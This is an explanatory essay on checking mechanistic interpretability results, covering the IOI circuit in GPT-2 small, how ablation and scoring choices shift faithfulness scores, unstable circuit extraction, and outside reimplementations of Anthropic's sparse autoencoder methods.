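# Releasing code and analysis for mechanistic interpretability studies

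## What an interpretability study claims and what it takes to check it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) rather than programming those computations directly. As a result, the network works without anyone knowing which algorithm the weights carry out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for recovering that algorithm: split the network into components, hypothesise what each component does, and test the hypothesis. They hope the answers will help people monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour and predict how those systems will act in new situations.

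A researcher uses code to feed text to a model, alter something inside it and record how the output changes. The paper describes this procedure in a few pages and reports the numbers. Whether anyone else can check those numbers depends largely on what the authors release with the paper.

### A circuit claim, by example

Almost any reader would continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Two names appear, one is repeated as the subject of the main clause, and the correct next word is the other name. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that carry information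 from earlier words in a text to later ones.

A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Wang and colleagues measure success on IOI by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). The average difference was 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but accuracy depends on the scoring rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also uses IOI in GPT-2 small, reports an accuracy of roughly 80%, presumably because the right name there has to beat every other token and not just the wrong name.

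A circuit is the part of a network's computation that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. It consists of a set of attention heads, neurons or features, and the connections between them. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for IOI contains 26 attention heads in seven classes (the abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28). They describe it as a short algorithm that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one.

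Three classes of heads do most of this. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence, where they read that position and reduce the next class's attention to "John". Name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. Two minor classes detect the repeated name by a second route. Another class makes the right answer less likely, and the last class contains backups that start copying names only when the name movers fail.

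Researchers who say they found a circuit are claiming that certain heads matter for the task, that each does the job its name suggests, and that together they account for most of the behaviour. Each claim needs its own experiment. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, then checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. For name movers it was there in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

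The claim also covers only what the attention heads do while the rest of the model is running. GPT-2 small has layers of neurons known as MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in all their main experiments. When they switched off every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The basic experiment is ablation: replace an activation (a value the network computes on its way to an output) with some other value, and see what the output loses. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write this in the notation of causal inference. For a model $M$, an input $x$ and a circuit $C$, the output of the circuit alone is

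$$C(x) = M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde{a})\big) \quad \text{for every activation } a \text{ outside } C,$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand and $\tilde{a}$ is the replacement.

The experimenter has to choose a value for $\tilde{a}$. Zero, the obvious choice, has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on an activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and instead used the mean over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"). This average removes information about which name occurred and the fact that one occurred twice, but keeps the information that a name belongs in that slot.

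Activation patching is the form of ablation in which the replacement comes from running the model on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. Then run it on the second, overwriting one component's activation with the saved one, and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If $L$ is the logit difference between the two answers, Paris minus Rome, the effect of patching component $k$ is

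$$\Delta_k = L\big(M(x_{\text{Colosseum}}) \text{ with } a_k \text{ taken from } x_{\text{Louvre}}\big) - L\big(M(x_{\text{Colosseum}})\big).$$

A large effect means the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. It doesn't show whether the component carries information that the two prompts share, such as their language or the fact that the answer is a city.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the answers can differ. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and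 breaking only one leaves it intact. The second case occurs in IOI, where Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model on the task. For IOI the usual measure is the share of the logit difference that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

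$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean of } L(C(x))}{\text{mean of } L(M(x))},$$

with $L$ now the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit falls 0.46 short, which makes 87%, though Miller and colleagues got quite different percentages for the same circuit by changing the details of the ablation.

A high score does not establish that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their proposed circuit did. The cruder circuit did worse on a second test, which checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The proposed circuit passed that test when they picked the heads at random or a class at a time. But Wang and colleagues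 report that when they searched for damaging combinations, they found some that made the circuit and model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire effect.

### Features from trained dictionaries

Wang and colleagues used attention heads as their units because the architecture supplies them. Many later studies use other units, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is possible as long as few features are active at a time. To try to separate these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the activations of the next layer instead of rebuilding those it reads. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT)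 reads one layer and predicts the outputs of that layer and later ones, so that researchers can draw circuits whose parts are features. The rewriting loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features which, when its inventors inserted it into GPT-4, cut the model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the dictionary's training text. SAEs trained on general text tended to lack good features for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. A claim about a circuit made of such features therefore depends on the dictionary used to find them.

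### What there is to release

The geophysicist Jon Claerbout and the statisticians who took up his ideas had a slogan that an article about computational research is only an advertisement for the scholarship, and the scholarship itself is the software and instructions that produced the figures. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the slogan to a 1995 paper by Buckheit and Donoho. For an interpretability study, this means roughly the following.

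- The model weights. GPT-2 small is public, so anyone can download the network that Wang and colleagues studied. A team that trains its own network has to supply it.
- The training code, if the authors trained anything, with its settings and its seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).
- The analysis code, which turns a trained model into the study's numbers and figures. The ablations, the averaging and the scoring all live here. Wang and colleagues published theirs.
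- The prompts, or the program that generates them. For IOI this means the templates and the lists of names, places and objects, and also the three-name sentences behind the mean ablation.
- Any trained dictionaries, with the list of features the authors picked out and the labels they gave them.
- The tables behind the figures, such as the effect of patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which a paper may show only as a coloured grid.

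A file that a result depends on is generally called an artifact. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a walkthrough of the code, so that a reader can see whether there is enough information to repeat the work.

### Three ways to check

The simplest check is to rerun the authors' own code on their own artifacts. Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his doctoral students to make this possible, thought that judging the outcome took no expertise, since "a clerk can do it". A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published numbers, which rules out a copying error or a leftover from an earlier version of the experiment. But it won't reveal a bug in the scoring function, which will give the same wrong number every time. A failed rerun can be more informative than a successful one, provided the artifacts survive. As Plesser (2018) notes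 in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, the cause may be a subtle difference in system software or a real error by the authors, and the preserved files help others trace it.

In a reimplementation, somebody rewrites the experiment's code from its description and compares the results. Agreement is stronger evidence here, because two people working separately are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, though both can still repeat a mistake in the description. If the results disagree, either implementation may have a bug, or the description may have left out a step. Donoho and colleagues, whom Barba quotes, argued that the only way to settle such a mismatch is to compare the two sets of code and data in detail. So even a reimplementer needs the original code when the results don't match.

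The remaining check is replication on new material, which tests the same claim on another model, dataset or task. Neither a rerun nor a faithful reimplementation can show whether a finding holds outside its original setting. Wang and colleagues did some of this testing themselves. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names as the name movers do. They also wrote new sentences in which "Mary" also appears twice, expecting a model that works by detecting duplicates to make more mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of these sentences, up from under 1%. This result supports their explanation, although they concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because a circuit may be real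 in GPT-2 small and absent elsewhere.

The literature has no settled names for these checks. In Claerbout's usage, to "reproduce" a result is to rerun it and to "replicate" it is to write new software, though Barba finds that many authors use "replicate" only for studies that collect new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society that awards badges to papers with checked artifacts, adopted the opposite convention in 2016 and swapped its two definitions in 2020, as *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) records. Other authors use the words interchangeably, and *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* still finds contradictory definitions in use. A reader told that a study "has been reproduced" therefore needs to find out what was run.

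### Why this field leans on its code

Outsiders can score a company's new translation system on a test set they trust, so they have a decent chance of catching a mistake in the company's own evaluation. Circuit claims mostly lack that safeguard. The 87% for IOI comes from an intervention the authors designed inside the model and a formula they chose to score it, and the result can't be checked against a list of the heads that GPT-2 small really uses, because no such list exists. Researchers do have some benchmarks with known answers, mainly small networks they build to carry out a given program, but these test the methods and can't confirm a finding about a model that learned its own algorithm.

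Even a plausible interpretation needs to be checked. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Peer review does not reliably catch such problems. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn the same kind of mathematical operation (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023; Stander and colleagues, 2024). A third study showed that both were partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

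Anyone with the model and the code can check a claim about a mechanism, because the claim implies that specific interventions will have specific results. Bai and colleagues chose interpretability as the testbed for their automated reviewer for this reason. By running the code, the reviewer found faults that the text of a paper could not have revealed.

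## Experimental choices that a paper omits and the code records

The formula for faithfulness doesn't specify the replacement value or exactly what counts as an activation outside the circuit. Two researchers who choose differently can both follow the formula correctly and still give the same circuit different scores. Research on this problem largely starts from Miller and colleagues, who in 2024 varied details of the test on other teams' published circuits and recorded how the scores changed.

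### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues break an ablation experiment into six choices. The table shows the options they list and what Wang and colleagues did to score the IOI circuit. A "clean" input is the sentence under study, and a "corrupted" input is a version of it with the crucial information changed.

| Choice | Options that Miller and colleagues list | IOI score by Wang and colleagues |
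|---|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | heads and MLPs; heads split into three inputs, plus MLPs; heads and single neurons; SAE features | heads |
| Component: what to overwrite | a node, an edge or a branch | nodes |
| Value: what to put in its place | an activation from another input, zero, a mean, or noise | mean |
| Token positions: where in the text to do it | everywhere, or according to the positions the circuit specifies | specified positions |
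| Direction | damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | damage a clean run |
| Set: which parts to overwrite | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

The component an experiment overwrites can be a node, an edge or a branch. Each node, such as a head or an MLP, adds its output to a running total that every later component reads, so overwriting a node changes the input to all of them. An edge connects one component to one later component, and overwriting it changes only what that later component receives. A branch is a complete path from input to output. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

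What counts as a good result depends on both the direction of patching and the set of components patched. Corrupting everything outside the circuit on a clean input should preserve performance, and restoring clean activations inside the circuit on a corrupted input should recover it. Both tests compare the result with the full model, but they aren't equivalent, because in the second the restored activations can also help produce the right answer through edges outside the circuit.

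Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations. Some make no sense, since inserting zeros cannot repair a corrupted run, but many remain. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. In one of the closest pairs, the study of how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year and the study of how a larger model recalls which sport an athlete plays differ only in token positions.

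### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads plus the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves many connections outside the circuit active. In a LessWrong post about their paper, Miller and colleagues give the example of the previous token heads, which carry information from one word to the next. These heads still send their output directly to the name movers during the test, although the circuit contains no such connection. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the circuit recovered close to 150% of the logit difference on average, compared with the published 87%. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit produces a larger logit difference in favor of "Mary" than the full model does, so the circuit that Wang and colleagues specified is less faithful than the one they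 tested.

Miller and colleagues also replaced the mean with activations from individual three-name sentences. The scores dropped systematically, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, without regard to the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the scores too. The position effect was reversed for another published circuit, which completes argument names in the documentation of Python functions, in a four-layer model without MLPs. Its score fell sharply when the ablation respected the specified positions. So a reader can't use a standard correction to convert a score from one method to another.

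The replacement value can matter even more in other settings, such as the sports circuit, where the test is whether the model ranks the right sport first out of three. Mean ablation of the whole model gives about 33%, which is chance. Resampling gives 0%, because the inserted activations come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit also scores 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the original study, whose authors wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit. It is also hard to establish from prose which method that study used. The table in Miller and colleagues' paper lists resampling, while their post describes mean ablation. Both may be true of different steps, but a reader can't tell from the two accounts.

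The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* shows how easily a researcher can miss the effect of the ablation method. In it, a hobbyist studying one SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B reports that setting a particular head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing it with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The hobbyist had half-drafted a write-up of a circuit with one head and one feature before trying the second method. The post covers one layer of one model, and the hobbyist warns against relying on the exact numbers, but a paper containing only the first result would have looked convincing.

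Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI score rises steadily as the reference dataset (the sentences over which the experimenter takes the mean) grows. They say in the post that about four sentences are enough to reproduce the 87%, and they suspect that a mean over so few sentences is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong names. A footnote gives a possible explanation for the small number. The official open-source version of the IOI code divides the number of sentences the user requests among all the templates, so a reasonable total yields only a handful per template. Miller and colleagues call this an oversight. The released code isn't what Wang and colleagues ran for the paper, but Miller and colleagues think the same lines were probably in both. Readers could not have discovered this from the paper, and Wang and colleagues may not have known it themselves.

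### The order of averaging

The faithfulness formula that Wang and colleagues used divides one mean by another. One can also divide sentence by sentence and average the percentages:

$$100 \times \text{mean of } \frac{L(C(x))}{L(M(x))}.$$

Take an invented example with two sentences. The full model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the means gives

$$\frac{(3 + 1.5)/2}{(4 + 1)/2} = \frac{2.25}{2.5} = 90\%,$$

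and averaging the percentages gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1.5}{1}\right) = \frac{0.75 + 1.5}{2} = 112.5\%.$$

Using the same model, circuit and sentences, one researcher reports that the circuit falls 10% short and another that it overshoots by 12.5%. If a paper includes only the sentence "the circuit recovers 90% of the logit difference on average", readers can't tell which calculation produced the number.

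On the real IOI data, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores. A peer reviewer of the IOI paper had raised the issue, and Miller and colleagues think Wang and colleagues' reply was mathematically mistaken, since the average of $1/y$ generally differs from 1 divided by the average of $y$. They consider averaging the per-sentence percentages more natural, but a single sentence can distort that average. If the full model barely prefers "Mary" in some sentence, with a logit difference of 0.02, and the circuit's difference is 2, that sentence scores 10,000%. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the full model's can also give a misleading score when the full model's positive and negative differences nearly cancel out.

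Miller and colleagues report outlier scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the scores for the middle half of the sentences span up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model well on average but badly on many individual sentences, because very high scores can offset very low ones. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit and its model differ most. It found that the IOI and Python circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. A mean score doesn't show these differences, so readers who want to see them need the scores for each sentence or the code that produces them.

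### A model whose program is known

Miller and colleagues used models with known algorithms to test whether this is only a problem of measurement, with a true circuit that better methods would find. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know what every part does. One such program computes, at each position in a string, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

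To calculate these shares, the model needs the number of characters it has read. An attention head in the second layer gets this number through an edge from the input and uses nothing else that the edge carries. Whether the edge counts as part of the circuit depends on what the experimenter replaces its activation with. If the replacement is zeros, the head loses the position and the output breaks, so the edge counts. If the replacement is the activation from another string, nothing changes, because the third character is in third position in that string too, and the edge is judged unnecessary.

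Conmy and colleagues had used this model and a second compiled one in 2023 to evaluate three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their reference circuits contained the edges that are necessary under zero ablation, but all three algorithms use resampling or approximate it. The evaluation therefore penalized the algorithms for leaving out edges that are unnecessary under resampling. Two of the algorithms also ranked nodes, although the reference circuits listed edges. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to the edges necessary under resampling and adapted those two algorithms to rank edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

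An error of this kind can make a good method look weak, and it can arise whenever researchers score a new algorithm against a circuit from the literature without matching the ablation used to find it. "The circuit for this task" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to isolate it. Under zero ablation, Miller and colleagues explain, the IOI circuit has to include the machinery that makes the model output a name at all, which it doesn't need under mean ablation. One reader objected in the comments on the post that a mean over ordinary web text would behave much like zero ablation, so "mean ablation" is an incomplete description without the dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise. They also agreed with another comment that once a researcher asks a clear enough question, there is a correct ablation for it. I think that's the right way to read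 the Tracr result too. The choice of ablation needn't be arbitrary, but a reader has to know what it was.

### Extracted circuits change too

Since 2024, researchers have moved on from rescoring fixed circuits to asking whether automated methods find the same circuit twice. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head counts as having three inputs, and patching them one at a time over a whole dataset is very expensive. Many teams therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, or a refinement called EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps between the clean and the corrupted input. They then keep the edges with the highest scores. To compare two circuits with edge sets $A$ and $B$, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

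$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the prompts as a random sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, ran the entire EAP-IG search on each, and compared the resulting circuits. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. For IOI, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. The Llama figure deserves some caution, because those circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the inputs, and low overlap is unsurprising among circuits that don't work.

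The results for changes of method in GPT-2 small are harder to dismiss. On IOI, the standard EAP-IG settings selected 20 edges, and a variant that takes gradients with respect to internal activations selected 5. The overlap was 0.042, which at those sizes is a single shared edge. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 11% and 10% of inputs. Taking the median of the scores instead of the sum, or patching with means, returned the same 20 edges as the standard settings. A researcher can't easily predict which settings will matter, and so which ones the paper has to mention.

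Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly, without the gradient shortcut, the effect of a typical edge still varied from input to input by about half its mean. The shortcut increases this variation, often to more than the mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that its method, CEAP, finds more consistent circuits than EAP-IG across samples of 1,000 prompts, with comparable faithfulness. It also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. If that's right, the list of templates is part of the result, and a paper that prints only two example sentences omits most of the list.

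A paper can also omit choices about how it compares models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in simple logical proofs, then tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero use the same attention heads. For each model, they ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them and took the top ten. The average overlap score was 0.666, which corresponds to roughly eight shared heads out of ten and looks like strong evidence for a common mechanism.

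Many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered heads first, so both lists tended to fill up with the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate analysis in which no ties occurred gave 0.006, about what random picks would give. The tie-breaking rule of a sorting function had produced almost the entire finding, and hardly any author would think to describe that rule in a paper. Some coarser results held up. When Sheng and Fu compared models from three training regimes, the ranking of their circuits by size stayed the same across variants of the extraction, although similar sizes don't show that the circuits contain the same parts.

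In the largest test so far, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) returned to IOI in GPT-2 small. He registered a plan in advance, then varied seven choices at once, including the search method, the ablation, the corrupted sentences and the evaluation metric, taking every option from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He turned each circuit into a short standard statement of where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

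The headline figures overstate the disagreement, for reasons that Mahale mostly sets out. His circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has a Jaccard index of only 0.001 with it, so the median overlap of 4% partly reflects differences in size. When he compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, against 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The smallest circuits also got the answer right only about half the time, so a sensible researcher would have discarded them. Still, a one-in-four chance that a second competent analyst contradicts the first is high for something meant to serve as evidence. The results come from a single-author preprint covering one model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

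Mahale tested whether two circuits succeed on the same sentences and found almost no agreement after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. In this setting, that counts against the view that the circuits only look different and carry out the same computation through interchangeable parts.

Circuit extraction can, however, be stable across random seeds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that extracts circuits from image classifiers using many randomly thinned copies of the dataset. Across 40 runs with different seeds on each of 100 image classes, the mean overlap was 0.973. But those runs differed only in the seed, which was the least important of the seven choices in Mahale's grid. *CIRCUS* (2026) accepts that results vary between methods and proposes reporting the variation.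 The analyst runs a family of configurations, counts how often each edge appears, and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. The experiments cover models of one to two billion parameters on short factual prompts, and the frequencies depend on which configurations the analyst includes.

### What a careful methods section can fix

These are largely failures of reporting that better methods sections would fix. All six of Miller and colleagues' choices fit into a sentence or two: "We replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean over 100 three-name sentences, separately at each token position, left the MLPs running, and divided the mean logit difference of the circuit by that of the full model." Miller and colleagues ask for a precise description of the procedure, and Sheng and Fu add the pruning threshold, the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline to the list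 of things to report. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines for the field and cite MIAME, a biology standard that sets the minimum a paper on microarray experiments has to report. Such rules take little effort to follow, and they help readers who will never run any code.

Even the model sentence above doesn't identify the 100 sentences or say whether there are 100 in total or 100 for each template. An author could add those facts, but only after realising that they matter. The tie-breaking rule affected Sheng and Fu's result because it was a program's default and nobody had to choose it. Nobody has to choose a library's default settings either. Méloux and colleagues urge researchers to report and justify their hyperparameters, and for their own experiments they refer the reader to the defaults of the EAP-IG library unless they say otherwise. That's a reasonable way to save space as long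 as the reader can get the same version of the library.

Prose also describes what the authors believe their program does. If a function divides the number of reference sentences among 15 templates and the author doesn't know it, even a careful methods section will give the wrong number. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post about the tests that Wang and colleagues proposed, argues that definitions which sound reasonable in words can give counterintuitive results once written out exactly. Code must define such tests exactly, but only the code that produced the paper's numbers is sure to contain the definitions the paper used. A version tidied afterwards may differ in the detail a reader wants to check, which is why Miller and colleagues could only call their explanation of the 87% likely.

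Published code lets other researchers check whether a result is fragile by changing one setting, such as Sheng and Fu's tie-breaking rule, with far less work than rebuilding the experiment. Mahale could test thousands of combinations because Miller and colleagues had released their ablation library, AutoCircuit. He also found that one of the seven search objectives in its documentation crashes on the IOI task in all 220 configurations he tried.

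## Reconstructing a result whose code was never published

Miller and colleagues, and later Mahale, could examine the IOI experiment in detail because GPT-2 small and code for the original study are public. Some of the best-known interpretability results come from companies that released neither the model nor the code. To check one of these, an outsider has to reimplement the method and test it on a different model, so a mismatch may come from a real difference between the models or from a mistake on either side.

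### Rebuilding Anthropic's sparse autoencoder

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and argued that the typical feature they found is interpretable. They published web pages for browsing the features and a long appendix of training advice, but no training code or weights. They also invited several outside researchers to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda, rebuilt the experiment. For *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he wrote his own training code and used an open one-layer model in place of Anthropic's. His setup differed from the original in many ways, and the table compares it with A/1, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues analysed in most detail.

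| | Bricken and colleagues (A/1) | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model's MLP layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Neuron type | ReLU | GELU |
| Text used to train the model | 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public dataset | 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code |
| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activations used to train the dictionary | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Shuffling of those activations | across 40 million texts | within a buffer, refilled when half empty |
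| Treatment of features that stop firing | point them at inputs the dictionary handles badly | give them new random weights |

Nanda reproduced the main result. Excluding very rare features, six of the first eight he looked at seemed interpretable, though he says he didn't study this rigorously. When he replaced the MLP layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model kept 92% of the benefit it gets from that layer. The baseline was setting the layer's activations to zero, which is weak because replacing them with their mean already scores 25% on the same scale.

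Nanda's dictionary had far more features that almost never fire than Anthropic's A/1 did. About 60% of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these ultra-rare features did not seem interpretable. For A/1, he reports that 4% of features are dead, meaning they never fire, and 7% are ultra-rare.

Nanda suspected the last row of the table, which covers the treatment of dead features. Bricken and colleagues stopped at four points in training to find features that had not fired for 12,500 steps. For each dead feature, they drew an input at random, favouring inputs that the dictionary reconstructed badly, and set the feature's direction to match that input. They also shrank the feature's input weights to a fifth of the usual size and reset the optimiser's state for the feature. Nanda, who calls his own version "the lazy route", gave new random weights to any feature that fired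 on fewer than one token in 100,000. His suspicion is reasonable, because Bricken and colleagues reported that their scheme worked better than random re-initialisation.

Nanda also trained on a quarter as much data as Bricken and colleagues, who found that longer training eliminates more of the ultra-rare features. In the comments on his post, he adds that he later used the same settings on a two-layer model, training on the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons, and got some dead features but fairly few ultra-rare ones. If he kept his simple resampling for that run, resampling can't explain the 60% by itself. With Anthropic's training code, he could have put the original resampling function into his own program and trained again in about 12 hours.

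Nanda also found a bug in his own code. Each feature has an output vector that the method keeps at length 1. Otherwise the training process can cheat, because it penalises large activations, and a feature with a vector twice as long needs only half the activation to have the same effect. Nanda removed the part of each update that pointed along the vector but did not reset the length afterwards. That isn't enough, since a step at right angles to a vector still makes it slightly longer. By Pythagoras, after $N$ such steps of size $\varepsilon$ the length is

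$$\sqrt{1 + N\varepsilon^2},$$

so 10,000 steps of size 0.01 stretch the vector from 1 to about 1.41.

The original paper's wording may have contributed to Nanda's bug. Bricken and colleagues write that they first reset the vectors' lengths after every step, and that "instead" removing the part of the update parallel to each vector gave slightly better results. A reader could easily conclude that the reset was no longer needed, although the appendix says elsewhere that the vectors have unit length. The code would have shown whether both steps were used. Nanda does not say how the bug arose, only that it may have affected his other results. Anthropic later dropped the unit-length constraint and multiplied the penalty by the vector's length. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, describes this as probably the most important change to the setup.

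The replication also revealed that nearly all the ultra-rare features had input weights pointing in the same direction, which appeared again in a second dictionary trained from a different seed. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model, but he could not work out what it meant. In February 2024 Anthropic offered an explanation. A few of the model's neurons are always weakly active, so a feature's weights on those neurons can provide an extra way to switch it off. Features that never come to represent anything useful end up with little weight on other neurons, so they all look alike. On this account the ultra-rare cluster is a by-product of training, as Bricken and colleagues had thought, though its direction depends on the model.

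Nanda released his code and two trained dictionaries, and one commenter used them straight away to compare his ultra-rare features with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's plots, these features had large negative biases, which make a feature harder to activate, but the ones in Nanda's dictionary did not. Nobody outside Anthropic could examine Anthropic's dictionary in the same way.

### A recipe that differed from the code

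A careful reimplementation can fail because the description is wrong, as happened with Anthropic's next method for dead features. In January 2024 Anthropic described "ghost grads", an extra term in the training loss meant to revive dead features. A dead feature's input to the ReLU function is negative. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a small change in the feature's weights doesn't change its output, and the gradient is zero. Ghost grads runs the dead features a second time with the exponential function instead of ReLU, scales down their combined output, and trains them to match whatever the live features failed to reconstruct. An input of −3 now gives $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ with a slope of 0.05, so training can update the feature's weights.

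Anthropic published its method for reviving dead features as a numbered list of steps in prose. Joseph Bloom, then in a research training programme, implemented it within about a week. He released 12 dictionaries and the training code with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), and overnight somebody pointed out an error. He had applied ReLU before the exponential. For a dead feature that gives $e^0 = 1$ with a slope of zero, which removes the gradient the method was supposed to provide. The dictionaries were still good, and the bug had gone unnoticed because Bloom had also cut the number of features, which reduces the number of dead ones. With the correct function he got fewer dead features.

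In February Anthropic reported a bug in its own code, which had marked every feature as dead for an initial stretch of training. The ghost term had therefore acted on the whole dictionary, not just on dead features. When the team removed the bug, the training loss got worse. Anyone who had followed the January steps exactly was therefore running a different method from Anthropic's, and apparently a worse one.

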